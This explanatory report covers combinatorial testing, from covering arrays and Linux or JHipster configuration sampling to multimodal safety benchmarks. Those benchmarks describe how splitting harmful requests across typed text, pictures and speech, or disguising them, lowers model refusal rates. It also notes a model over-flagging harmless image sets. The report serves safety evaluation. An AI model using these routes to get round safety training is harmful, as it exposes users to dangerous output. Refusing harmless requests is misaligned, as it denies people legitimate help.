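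A higher-strength array doesn't make up for badly chosen test values. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity, which was higher than Ariane 4's, caused a software conversion to fail. Only one condition triggered that failure, but testers who had listed only Ariane 4's velocities would have missed it with an array of any strength. In LogiGear Magazine's interview *D. Richard Kuhn*, Kuhn says that the choice of test values is critical unless a variable has only a few discrete values, and that every test method has this problem. He also says that the finding comes with many caveats and that "we don't want to oversell this".

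An array also doesn't reflect how people use a product. Typed English on the first turn with no tool may be the most common way to use a chat model, yet it gets one of the nine tests, as does spoken Swahili with web search. A team with time for only a few tests may do better to test the most common or most dangerous uses first, then run the array.

### No comparable count for language models

Nobody has published a comparable distribution for language models, showing what share of a large set of failures needed one condition, two conditions and so on. Testers are using combinatorial methods on these models anyway, as *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper cites Kuhn's studies of ordinary software as evidence that small combinations catch most faults.

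*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) is the closest counterpart to the bug-report studies. It analyses 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and traces most of them to the surrounding set-up, such as configuration and deployment, rather than to flaws in the model itself. The researchers have released their labelled data, so somebody could try to count how many conditions each failure required. However, the counts would mostly describe the software that runs the models and reveal little about when a model gives a harmful answer.

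*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examines models' own mistakes. The researchers ran models on mathematics problem templates, filling in every possible value of the numbers, and found that failures clustered heavily on a few values. This resembles the single-condition failures in the NIST studies, but the experiment varied numbers inside a fixed problem and did not count how many separate conditions a failure needed.

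*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) sorts effects inside language models by the number of input variables involved. Effects involving few variables stayed relatively stable under small changes to the prompt's template. This measures how much a model's processing shifts with wording, and a change in wording need not cause a failure.

In safety testing, *STELLAR* (2026) describes a tool that searches for inputs that make language-model applications fail. The paper compares this tool with a method based on four-way combinations of features by counting how many failing inputs each finds in a fixed time. To get a distribution like NIST's, researchers would have to remove the conditions from each failing input one at a time and see how few still produce the failure.

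Until someone does this for a large set of unsafe responses, a developer can work out exactly which combinations an array covers but not what share of the model's failures it is likely to catch. For ordinary software, the share of failures that testing every pair of conditions is certain to catch ranged from 53% to 97%. People wrote the branches in those programs, whereas a chat model learns to refuse through training, so its share could fall outside that range.

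## How are products with thousands of optional features tested?

Some programs have thousands of optional features and hundreds of thousands of rules about which can be combined. Engineers treat such a program as a software product line, a family of programs that share most of their code and differ in their optional features. *What's in a Feature?* (Classen, Heymans and Schobbens, 2008) gives the example of a company that sells smart-home systems. One customer might want a burglar alarm and automatic calls to the police, while another wants only heating control and a ceiling fan.

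The kernel of the Linux operating system is a much larger example. Whoever builds a kernel chooses which processors, file systems, network protocols and devices it will support. Kuiter, Sundermann and colleagues (2024), in *How Configurable is Linux?*, list a published count of 3,284 options for 2005, and *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale* (2025) reports more than 15,000. Researchers do not agree on how to count the options, and published figures for one 2018 version are 13,379 and 22,352. Counting the valid configurations is harder, and Thüm (2020) reported that none of the tools in an earlier comparison had managed it for Linux.

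### From a tree of features to a list of products

A feature model lists a product line's features and the rules for combining them. *Variability Modeling in the Real* describes feature models as "tree-like menus of configuration options" with added rules that cut across the branches. A feature can be on only if the feature above it in the tree is on. Rules that cut across branches include "A requires B" and "A excludes B".

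Take an invented chat assistant with five optional features: speech input (S), spoken replies (R), email (E), email attachments (A) and image input (I). In the tree, spoken replies come under speech input, and attachments come under email. Two rules cut across the branches: attachments require image input, and speech input excludes email. Together, the four rules make a logical formula:

(R → S) ∧ (A → E) ∧ (A → I) ∧ ¬(S ∧ E)

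The arrow means "requires", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A configuration is valid if it makes the whole formula true.

Five on-off features have 2⁵ = 32 configurations. With speech on, email must be off, so attachments must be off too. Spoken replies and image input can each be on or off, which makes four valid configurations. With speech off, spoken replies must be off, and there are three cases:

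- Email off: attachments are off and image input is free, which makes two.
- Email on without attachments: image input is free, which makes two.
- Email on with attachments: image input must be on, which makes one.

The total is nine.

A satisfiability solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. It picks a value for one feature, follows the consequences, and goes back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. To list every valid configuration, a tester runs the solver, adds a rule that forbids the configuration it found, and repeats this until no valid configurations remain.

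Solvers can also build covering arrays that respect the rules. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Mercan and Yilmaz, 2016) describes a method in which the solver first checks each pair of values against the rules. For example, it rejects spoken replies with email, a pair the rules exclude indirectly. If a pair is possible, the program adds it to an existing test that can include it, or starts a new test. Of the assistant's 40 pairs, 33 are possible, and six of its nine valid configurations are enough to cover them.

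### Ways to choose configurations

*42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski, 2014) includes a tiny program that is useful for comparing the main methods. A variable x starts at 1. One optional feature adds 1 to x, another subtracts 1, and the program then divides 2 by x. It crashes only when the subtracting feature is on and the adding feature is off, because x is then zero.

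- Pairwise sampling, or t-wise sampling in general, uses a covering array. It is certain to include the crash, which needs one pair of settings.
- Random sampling picks valid configurations by chance. Each pick has a one in four chance of including the crash.
- One-enabled sampling turns on each feature in turn with as many others off as the rules allow, and one-disabled sampling does the reverse. Either would expose the crash.
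- Most-enabled-disabled sampling uses just two configurations, one with as much as possible on and one with as much as possible off. It misses the crash, because x is 1 in both.

Random sampling is complicated because most random choices of features break the rules. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) found that only 24% of random configurations of heavily constrained programs were valid. Tossing a coin only for features that the rules haven't already settled avoids this problem but makes some products more likely than others. If the chat assistant's features were taken in the order listed, this method would produce the version with only email one time in 16 and the version with no optional features one time in eight. A fair method would produce each one time in nine.

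A family-based analysis examines all variants at once instead of sampling them. It analyzes their shared code once and treats them separately only where they differ. In the small program, it would record that x is 2 with only the adding feature on, 0 with only the subtracting feature on, and 1 otherwise. It would find the crash and the exact conditions that cause it.

*Test them all, is it worth it?* (Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers have applied type checking, one form of this analysis, to the whole Linux kernel. But Medeiros and colleagues say that such tools are hard to set up, detect only narrow classes of faults and can raise false alarms. Most testing tools still handle one configuration at a time, so developers have to choose a sample of configurations to test.

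### Which faults the samples missed

Abal and colleagues searched more than 400,000 changes to Linux for fixes to bugs that occurred in some configurations but not others, and analysed 42 of these bugs by hand. Twelve involved three or more features, and none involved more than five. The compiler could have reported 17 of the 42 bugs as errors or warnings, so the developers had presumably never compiled the affected configurations.

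A kernel with every feature on would have exposed only 20 of the 42 bugs, because the other 22 needed at least one feature to be off. Classen and colleagues describe how this can happen. Two features that write logs to the same printer can block each other when a third feature, which lets them share it, is off.

Abal and colleagues therefore proposed one-disabled sampling, which tests configurations with a single feature turned off. It would have exposed 40 of the 42 bugs; the other two required at least two features to be off. This 95% rate is probably too optimistic, because it ignores the rules about which features can be combined and was measured on the same bugs that suggested the method. When Medeiros and colleagues tested one-disabled sampling on a larger collection, it caught about 80% of the faults, even though 30 of them came from the earlier study.

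That larger collection had 135 known faults from 24 programs written in C. Medeiros and colleagues counted a fault as caught if at least one chosen configuration contained it, which assumes that a tester would notice it there. They first treated each source file separately and ignored the rules. Under these easy conditions, pairwise sampling caught more than 92% of the faults, and covering every five-way combination caught them all. Most-enabled-disabled sampling caught about 80% with an average of 1.3 configurations per file, compared with ten for six-way combinations. One fault appeared only when seven options were off, one more condition than any failure in the NIST studies required, but turning every option off exposed it.

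The researchers then removed the simplifications one at a time, using 47 faults from Linux and BusyBox, a set of Unix utilities. With the rules included, pairwise sampling caught 33 faults instead of 39, and some of the faults it missed involved only two options. The sampling tool used shortcuts to handle so many rules, which left some possible pairs uncovered. When sampling triples, it ran out of memory on Linux even with 120 gigabytes.

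Treating the whole Linux kernel as one system, instead of sampling each file separately, made even pairwise sampling impossible. One-enabled and one-disabled sampling still worked, but each needed almost 8,000 configurations. Whole-system sampling matters because some faults involve several files. Turning options on or off one at a time exposed all seven of the Linux faults of this kind that Medeiros and colleagues had. Most-enabled-disabled sampling exposed five of them with two configurations, so it is a sensible first test for a very large system.

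The number of conditions a fault needs also depends on what researchers count. Linux's build system, which selects the source files that go into the program, includes 97% of them only in certain configurations. When Medeiros and colleagues also counted the conditions for including a file, the share of faults that needed only one option fell from 40% to 17%.

Both studies relied on known faults. Halin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every configuration of a reduced version of JHipster, a smaller product line that generates web applications. Its users choose a database, a login method and other components. The full model had 48 features, 15 rules and 162,508 valid configurations. The researchers narrowed it, for example by leaving out a proprietary database, and tested all 26,256 remaining configurations. Building the test system took eight person-months, and the tests ran on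 80 machines over four nights.

More than a third of the configurations, 9,376, failed to compile or build. Almost all of these failures came from six faults. Five of the faults required a combination of two features, and one required four. Combining the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool accounted for 37% of the failures. The researchers could then see how many of the six faults each sampling method would have found. Fractions in the table are averages over repeated samples.

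| Method | Configurations | Faults found, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| JHipster's own selection | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 |
| Most-enabled-disabled | 2 | 0.7 |
| One-disabled | 34 | 2.4 |
| One-enabled | 34 | 3.1 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 |
| Every triple | 126 | 6 |

Pairwise sampling was only slightly better than random sampling on average, but the two methods tend to miss different faults. The pairwise sample missed the fault that needs four features. That fault affects 1,468 configurations, or 5.6% of the total, so 41 random picks would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Another fault occurs when an application combines the MongoDB database with login through a social network. Only 128 configurations contain that pair, so 41 random picks would have an 18% chance of including one, whereas a pairwise sample always does.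 Random sampling is therefore good at finding faults that affect many configurations, however many features they involve, while pairwise sampling finds even rare faults if they need only two features.

One-disabled sampling did much worse on JHipster than on Linux. This is probably because many of JHipster's features are alternatives, such as different databases, so no configuration can have nearly all of them on. The results of most-enabled-disabled sampling depended heavily on which configurations happened to be chosen, because several tied for having the most features on or off. When Halin and colleagues took the first ones that the solver returned, as Medeiros and colleagues had done, they found no faults.

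JHipster's developers had chosen their 12 configurations mainly for popularity, using data that users sent in. All 12 worked. The developers argued that missing a fault in a popular option could force an emergency release, while missing one in a rare option would not. They also had to keep each round of tests short, because every proposed change had to wait for the results. Even the 41 configurations needed for pairwise sampling were too many to test.

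The tests covered every configuration but ran, on average, only about 45% of the lines of Java code in each application, so they could have missed faults in the rest.

### Retesting after one feature is added

When developers change a product, they rerun old tests to check that nothing has broken, which is called regression testing. *Analyzing the Impact of Feature Changes in Linux* (Ziegler, Rothberg and Lohmann, 2016) describes automated testing as an integral part of the Linux kernel's development. But developers cannot rerun every test in every configuration after each change, so they have to decide what to test again.

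Suppose the developers of the five-feature chat assistant add a calendar tool, which can be on or off in any configuration. The number of valid configurations doubles from nine to 18. If the assistant behaves exactly as before when the calendar is off, the old results still hold, and the developers only have to test the nine configurations with the calendar on.

Two new tests are enough to cover every possible pair that includes the calendar being on. One also has speech input and spoken replies on, and the other has email, attachments and image input on, so each old feature is on in one test and off in the other. To cover every triple that includes the calendar being on, the developers can turn the calendar on in the six configurations that already cover all pairs of the old features.

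Testing the calendar by itself would miss the extra code that developers often write to make two features work together. Apel and colleagues call this coordination code, and the product includes it only when both features are on.

Other methods save work by repeating fewer tests. Halin and colleagues describe a tool called SPLat that records which options a test reads as it runs, then repeats the test only with different settings of those options. If a test of image input never reads the calendar setting, it doesn't need to be run with the calendar both on and off. Incremental sampling instead describes each product by its differences from one that developers have already tested, and uses those differences to decide which tests to repeat.

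These savings depend on knowing which behaviour a change can affect. Developers can sometimes check this directly if they add the feature when they compile the program. If the compiler produces the same program as before when the new feature is off, the old test results for that program still apply. Retraining a chat model doesn't guarantee this, because it can change behaviour throughout the model.

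In Linux, the effects of a change are often hard to trace. In 30 of the 42 bugs that Abal and colleagues studied, at least one of the features involved came from a different part of the kernel than the bug. The source file for one Bluetooth driver contains no visible options, but once the compiler brings in the shared files that the driver uses, the code contains thousands of conditions involving about 400 features.

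Changing a rule can also introduce a bug. To prevent a build error, a Linux developer made one driver require another feature. The new rule prevented the error but led to a crash when a third feature was off. Another developer later fixed the crash by removing the rule and changing which feature controlled part of the driver's code.

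## Does safety learned on text carry over to speech, images and mixtures?

A developer who adds speech or image input to a chat model usually already has plenty of safety test results for text. Those results would still be useful if the model treated a harmful request the same way whatever its form. Researchers check this by presenting the same harmful requests in several forms, such as typed, spoken, and written inside a picture. If only the form changes, any difference in the answers should come from the form.

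Changing only a request's modality is difficult. A model may mishear a recording and give a confused reply that can look like good behaviour. Many tests also split the request, putting the harmful part in a recording and an instruction in text, which changes the request's structure as well as its modality.

### One request in 24 forms

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, took 972 harmful requests from five existing test sets, covering eight kinds of harm such as fraud and hate speech. They turned the key phrase of each request into pictures, videos and synthetic speech. The pictures and videos show a generated scene, the words themselves, or both, and the speech comes with or without background noise. This gives 24 forms:

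- Four use a single input: text, image, video or audio.
- Eight pair a typed instruction with one other input, which can be any of six kinds of picture or video or two kinds of audio.
- Twelve combine a typed instruction, a picture or video, and audio. The picture and the audio both carry the harmful content, so these are not requests that become harmful only in combination.

Together they make 23,328 tests. Two AI models checked whether each generated picture and video matched its phrase. The team regenerated those that didn't, and people settled the last 96 cases.

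A model that doesn't understand a request can't comply with it. Pan and colleagues therefore also asked the model a harmless question about each input, such as what it could see or hear, and counted the request only if the model described the input correctly. If a model understands 60 out of 100 noisy recordings and gives harmful answers to 30 of those 60, its ordinary attack success rate is 30%, but its rate conditional on understanding is 50%. However, a model may understand different requests in different forms, in which case the comparison no longer uses exactly the same requests.

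The safety score combines this conditional rate, A, with the share of understood requests that the model refuses, R:

safety score = (1 − A) × (1 + R/2) / 1.5

A model that refuses everything gets a safety score of 1, and one that never refuses but always answers harmlessly gets 0.67. The consistency score is e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the model's 24 safety scores. It equals 1 if all the scores are the same and falls to 0.61 if σ is 0.1. Unified-IO2 had the highest consistency score of the 11 models, 0.83, but the lowest average safety score, 0.30.

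Five language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people decided the cases that split three to two. On a sample of 500 responses, the judges matched the human majority on 92.2% of all labels and 89.6% of labels about harm, so very small differences between forms mean little.

### What happened as inputs were combined

Every model's average safety score was lower with two inputs than with one, and lower still with three. The table also gives each model's score on the form where it scored lowest.

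| Model | One input | Two inputs | Three inputs | Worst form | Inputs in worst form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 | text, audio |
| gemini-3-pro | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | text, image, audio |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.52 | text, image, audio |
| gemini-3-flash | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.49 | text, image, audio |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 | text, image, audio |
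| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | text, image, audio |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.37 | text, audio |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 | text, image |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 | text, video, audio |
| Unified-IO2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 | text, image, audio |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.19 | text, image |

Averaged over the 11 models, the conditional attack success rate was 16% with one input, 31% with two and 37% with three, so most of the increase came with the second input.

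Scores on the worst forms matter because an average can hide them. VITA-1.5 scored 0.90 with single inputs, level with the best model, but 0.35 on its worst form. Gemini-3-pro averaged 0.78 and scored 0.60 on its worst form, though that drop is probably overstated. Putting the model's published harm and refusal rates into the formula gives an overall average of about 0.69, which is too far below 0.78 to be explained by averaging over the forms.

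Seven of the 11 models did worst on a form with three inputs. This is weak evidence that three-input mixtures are worse than others, because half of the 24 forms have three inputs, so chance would produce five or six. The evidence about background noise is stronger, because only seven of the 24 forms include noisy speech, yet seven of the 11 models did worst on one of them.

The averages by number of inputs are main effects, so they don't show whether two inputs are dangerous together or whether one of them is dangerous by itself. For MiniCPM-o-2.6, the paper gives enough detail to distinguish these cases. The second row of this table follows from the published average for all four single-input forms.

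| Form of the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Typed text alone | 15.6% |
| Image, video or audio alone, on average | 18.3% |
| Typed instruction and words in a picture | 62.3% |
| Typed instruction and speech | 49.8% |
| Typed instruction, words in a picture and speech | 61.3% |

Sending the whole request through a new modality made little difference to the rate of harmful answers on average, but splitting it between typed text and another modality roughly tripled or quadrupled that rate. This is an interaction because text and the other inputs were each fairly safe alone but unsafe when combined.

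Adding speech to the picture and the typed instruction made no further difference. If the picture and the speech had each added their own risk, the expected rate for all three inputs would be 96% when adding percentage points, or 90% when multiplying odds. The observed rate was 61%. For this model, the three-input mixture fails because of a pair of inputs within it, so testing every pair of modalities would have found the problem.

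### Which training data repaired the gap

Pan and colleagues then tried to make MiniCPM-o-2.6 safer by training a separate copy on each of four existing safety datasets, two containing only text and two containing images with text. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect safety score each dataset closed.

| Training data | Text | Picture and text | Speech and text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
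| HH-Harmless (text) | 48% | 25% | 37% | 26% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 28% | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 48% | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 48% | 61% | 52% | 54% |

Each dataset helped most on the modality it contained. But the image datasets also matched or beat the text datasets on typed requests and beat them on speech, although none of the four datasets contained speech. This may be because the image datasets taught the model to refuse requests split between two inputs, but the datasets also differ in content and training method, so the experiment can't confirm this. Even after training on images and text, the model gave harmful answers to 20% to 25% of the requests that used all three inputs.

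A natural remedy is to convert the training data into the missing modalities. The researchers made four versions of HH-Harmless and four of VLGuard, trained a copy of the model on each, and tested each copy on the matching form. These copies did slightly better than copies trained on the original data. The same amount of matching data improved safety least for the three-input form.

They also tried three methods that intervene while the model is answering, without changing its weights. None closed more than 35% of the gap on any of the four forms.

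### Speech and language together

RedVox covers five languages, while Omni-SafetyBench doesn't vary language. Savoldi and colleagues used regressions to test whether speech is riskier in some languages than in others. The regressions estimate how much each condition multiplies the odds of an unsafe or borderline answer, while accounting for the fact that some requests and speakers draw more such answers than others.

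The first regression, fitted to 34,192 responses, estimates the main effects. Compared with text alone, the odds were about 2.6 times as high with speech and 1.5 to 1.7 times as high when the whole request was typed and came with a meaningless clip. Compared with English, the odds were 2.1 times as high in Spanish, 1.9 times in Italian and 1.8 times in French. The odds in German were 1.3 times as high, but this difference was not statistically significant. The choice of model had a far larger effect than any of these, with Voxtral's odds 29 times those of GPT-realtime-2.

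Another regression added interaction terms between language and modality and between model and modality. The next table shows the language-modality terms, with statistically significant ones in bold. A value of 1 means that switching from text to the new modality multiplies the odds by the same amount as in English.

| Language | Ambient noise | Background voices | Silence | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
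| Italian | **1.4** | 1.3 | **1.3** | **1.8** |
| French | **1.7** | **1.6** | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | **2.7** | **2.7** | **1.9** | **1.9** |
| German | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | **1.7** |

Moving from text to speech raised the odds 1.9 times as much in Spanish as in English, so spoken Spanish is worse than the separate effects predict. Ten of the 16 terms are significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. German shows why interactions need their own test. Its main effect was too small to distinguish it from English, but moving to speech was significantly more harmful in German than in English.

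The effect of modality also depended on the model. Moving from text to the audio and speech conditions raised the odds significantly more for Phi4-Multimodal and Voxtral than for GPT-realtime-2, by a factor of 2.4 to 5.9. The other open-weight models generally showed smaller differences in the same direction. Neither Gemini model showed a significantly larger increase than GPT-realtime-2.

GPT-realtime-2 is an awkward baseline for this comparison because 9.9% of its responses were "safe by accident", meaning it misunderstood the request and gave a harmless answer to something else. If such misunderstandings were more common with speech, they would hide some of the model's own weakness and make the other models' increases look larger.

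The regression includes pairs of conditions but not combinations of three, so it can't show, for example, whether Voxtral is especially weak in spoken Spanish. The Spanish estimates also rest on only three volunteers' voices in the released data, compared with ten for English.

Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge and checked it against 250 responses labelled by people. GPT-5.5 labelled only 57% of the unsafe responses as unsafe, but it usually labelled the rest as borderline. The regressions group unsafe and borderline responses together, which removes most of that error.

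### Refusals that survived the move to speech

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much more reassuring results in *VoxSafeBench*. They gave models openly harmful requests in English and Chinese, as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as synthetic speech with varied voices and background sounds. Seven of the eight models and model variants accepted both text and speech. Among these, the largest drop in refusal rate from text to speech was 4.4 percentage points, for Gemini-3-Flash in Chinese. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of typed requests in English but 92.1% of the same requests in clean speech.

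For plain harmful requests, speech had almost no main effect. For other requests, the same benchmark found large effects that differed between models. When users asked the models to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and passwords, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed them in 24% of typed tests and 78% of clean spoken ones, while Mimo-Audio's rate fell from 81% typed to 75% spoken. Refusal rates also moved in opposite directions when requests were disguised to get past a model's safety training. In English, Gemini-3-Flash refused 17% of these requests as text and 48% as speech, while Kimi-Audio refused 78% as text and 63% as speech. These are interactions between model and modality, although Wang and colleagues, unlike Savoldi and colleagues, did not test them statistically.

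The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Qwen3-Omni is the only model they share, and both found it robust. In RedVox, only one type of audio made it less safe than text, and in VoxSafeBench it refused 98% of plain English requests in both text and speech. Voxtral and Phi4-Multimodal, which had the largest speech effects in RedVox, were not tested in VoxSafeBench. Running those two models on the VoxSafeBench requests would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models.

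The tasks differ too. VoxSafeBench presents the whole request as speech, while RedVox has a volunteer speak the harmful part and adds a typed question. This difference may matter, because MiniCPM-o-2.6 handled whole requests well and split ones badly. But it can't be the full explanation, because in RedVox even a silent clip weakened refusals when the whole request was typed. RedVox also includes requests that endorse stereotypes, which drew more unsafe and borderline answers than criminal or dangerous requests did. VoxSafeBench tests stereotypes separately, and the Gemini models lost 4 to 25 points on that test when moving from text to speech.

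Scoring could widen the gap further, because RedVox counts a borderline answer as a failure, whereas VoxSafeBench counts a harmless deflection as a refusal. VoxSafeBench also discarded any synthetic clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, so the models it tested received clearer speech than many users would produce. Openly harmful requests may be so easy to recognise that a model still refuses them even when its tendency to refuse is modestly weakened.

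Some voice products avoid part of this problem by transcribing speech and passing the transcript to a text model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* distinguishes these cascaded systems from models that process sound directly. Cascaded systems can use the text model's existing safety training, but they add transcription errors and lose the speaker's tone and apparent age.

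Models that do process the sound often fail to use the information in it when they answer. Wang and colleagues played requests in a child's voice, such as how to use a power drill, where a good answer would take the speaker's age into account. Gemini-3-Pro took it into account in 39.5% of cases, and in 85% when the researchers stated in text that the speaker was a child. Qwen3-Omni could tell a child from an adult 90% of the time when asked directly, but took the child's age into account in only 0.5% of its answers.

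### Adding a picture or moving the request into it

Speech tests often add a new input and move the harmful content into it at the same time. Experiments with images help separate these two changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, built a factorial test from 472 harmful requests, with eight image conditions and three kinds of typed query. The image conditions include no image, a blank image, an ordinary photograph, a harmful image, and harmful words drawn as a picture.

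When the harmful request stayed in the typed text, most of the ten models refused about as often with an image as without one. But adding a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9% and raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 85.6% to 95.6%. A blank image had the same effect on Qwen3-VL-2B. An average over these two models would show almost no effect of images.

Moving the harm out of the typed text had a larger effect. With a neutral typed instruction and a harmful picture, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%. All ten models refused more often when the picture contained harmful words, with rates of 62% to 100%. Li and colleagues think reading the words triggers the refusal behaviour the models learned from text. In each model they found a small group of neurons, 88 on average, that strongly affects refusals. Disabling these neurons reduced refusals in all the image conditions.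 The researchers found no comparably small group for harmful pictures.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, used 972 pairs of text-only and image-and-text requests to test how moving part of a harmful request into a picture affects refusals. The refusal rate fell by an average of 32 percentage points in four open models, 26 in GPT-5.4-mini and 22 in Gemini-3-Flash. When the models didn't refuse the image version, at least 83% of their answers fully or partly addressed the harmful request, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the drop.

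To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' internal states. Harmful text usually moves a model's internal state into a region where the model refuses, but most harmful image-and-text requests did not. When the researchers pushed the internal state for an image request into that region, the model refused, even if the request was harmless. So the refusal behaviour learned from text still works with images, but harmful images often fail to trigger it. Training the four open models to move harmful image requests into the region raised their average refusal rate to 99%. *MMAligner* reports a loss of under 2% in general performance.

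*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that replacing an unsafe typed prompt with a neutral one reduced refusals in every model tested.

Whether a model appears safer with images or with text can depend on how researchers convert the image request into text. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, replaced each picture with a written caption and kept the original typed prompt. On requests from a collection called MM-SafetyBench, harmful answers fell from 66% to 48% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but rose from 38% to 59% for Llama 3.2-vision. Zhang and colleagues tested the same Llama model on requests from the same collection and found that it was safer with text. Their text versions state the harmful request plainly, while a caption only describes what the picture shows.

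### The same voice in a different product

The product a model runs in can also change how it behaves. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested protective advice rather than refusals. They gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok the same account of a person injured in a fight, 30 times in each of three settings. In the typed chat product, every response advised the person to get medical care. In the voice product, Claude and Gemini each gave this advice in 25 of 30 responses, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10.

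When the researchers sent the recordings through the companies' programming interfaces instead, all 30 responses from each model gave the advice, so speech alone doesn't explain the drop. Claude received a transcript and measurements of the voice because its interface doesn't accept audio. Shorter answers don't fully explain the drop either, because GPT's spoken and typed answers were about the same length. The experiment can't isolate the cause because it used only one story, and the programming interfaces and consumer products ran different versions of the models. But a developer who tested speech only through the programming interface would have recorded a perfect result for all four models and missed the drop in the voice product.

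## How do harmless inputs combine into a harmful result?

Suppose a user sends a chat model a photograph taken at the edge of a cliff and asks, "Where should I stand for the most dramatic shot?" The photograph is an ordinary holiday picture, and the question would be fine with a picture of a garden. Together they call for a warning, because a model that suggests moving closer to the edge could get someone killed.

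A filter that checks each input separately can't block this pair without also blocking people who only want to know what kind of rock the photograph shows, or who ask the same question in a garden.

A slightly better filter might give each input a risk score and block any pair whose total exceeds a limit. This could work for the cliff, but not when the danger depends on how the inputs match. For example, a photograph of a shallow or deep pool could be paired with a question about how to dive in or where a small child who can't swim could stand. Diving is dangerous in the shallow pool, and standing is dangerous for the child in the deep one. The two dangerous pairs contain the same four inputs as the two safe pairs, so the combined score of the dangerous pairs equals that of the safe pairs. No limit can therefore block both dangerous pairs and allow both safe ones, so the filter has to consider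 the picture and the question together.

### Seeing the hazard and missing the danger

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) described the problem early and introduced a benchmark with 167 hand-written cases and 102 written with AI help. Many concern everyday mistakes, such as microwaving an egg or flying a kite near power lines. The safety filters of two commercial services passed about 95% of the inputs. Human judges then rated the answers of 15 models to the hand-written cases. GPT-4V did best, with 53% of its answers rated safe, and 13 of the models gave safe answers less than half the time.

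Misreading the picture explains only some of these failures. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models on 60 pairs of inputs, one with a safe picture and one with an unsafe picture. Each model correctly answered a question about what the pictures showed for 48 to 51 pairs, but correctly judged the safety of both inputs for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe picture safe, it had perceived the picture correctly. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) likewise found that models reliably read a picture and its caption but often failed to connect them.

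Harmless pictures can also combine into a harmful message without any text. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, collected sets of individually harmless pictures that together convey something harmful. Four commercial moderation services caught only 10% to 30% of these sets, even when the researchers joined the pictures into one image so that the services could process them together. General-purpose models did much better, with GPT-5.4 catching 76%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86% and Claude Opus 4.6 94%. But they also flagged 6%, 19% and 33% of the safe sets, respectively, so part of Claude's high score came from flagging too many sets. All three models had helped to label the data, which may have inflated their scores.

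### One target, several arrangements

To find out whether combining inputs makes a model less safe, researchers need to keep the harmful result the same and vary how a user asks for it. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniSAFE* for models that can produce both text and pictures. They started from short descriptions of prohibited content, expanded each into a specific target, and worked backwards to inputs that could produce it.

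The 781 picture targets have four versions each and the 1,226 text targets have three each, which makes 6,802 cases in seven arrangements. Three AI models judged whether each output was harmful. The table gives the average percentage of harmful outputs for three of the tested models. OmniGen2 is an open model, so anyone can download its weights.

| What the user supplies | Output | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5 | OmniGen2 |
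|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed description | picture | 26.4 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| Picture and editing instruction | picture | 29.0 | 51.6 | 44.9 |
| Two pictures and an instruction to combine them | picture | 34.8 | 43.5 | 26.1 |
| Typed description, then three rounds of edits | picture | 31.3 | 53.9 | 17.4 |
| Typed request | text | 6.2 | 36.4 | 44.3 |
| Request written inside a picture | text | 5.5 | 26.5 | 32.8 |
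| Picture and typed question | text | 12.7 | 36.0 | 34.6 |

GPT-5 produced harmful pictures for 26.4% of typed descriptions and 34.8% of requests to combine two pictures. Both kinds of request had the same targets, so the difference of 8.4 percentage points comes from how the request was made. That difference is more than three times its standard error of roughly 2.3 points, and each of the three judges found more harmful results for the requests to combine pictures, by 4 to 14 points.

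GPT-5's rates for text output were much lower, at 5.5% to 12.7%. This doesn't prove that its text safeguards are better by the same margin, because the text and picture targets differ. For example, only the text targets include cybersecurity and privacy, and only the picture targets include misuse of copyrighted characters.

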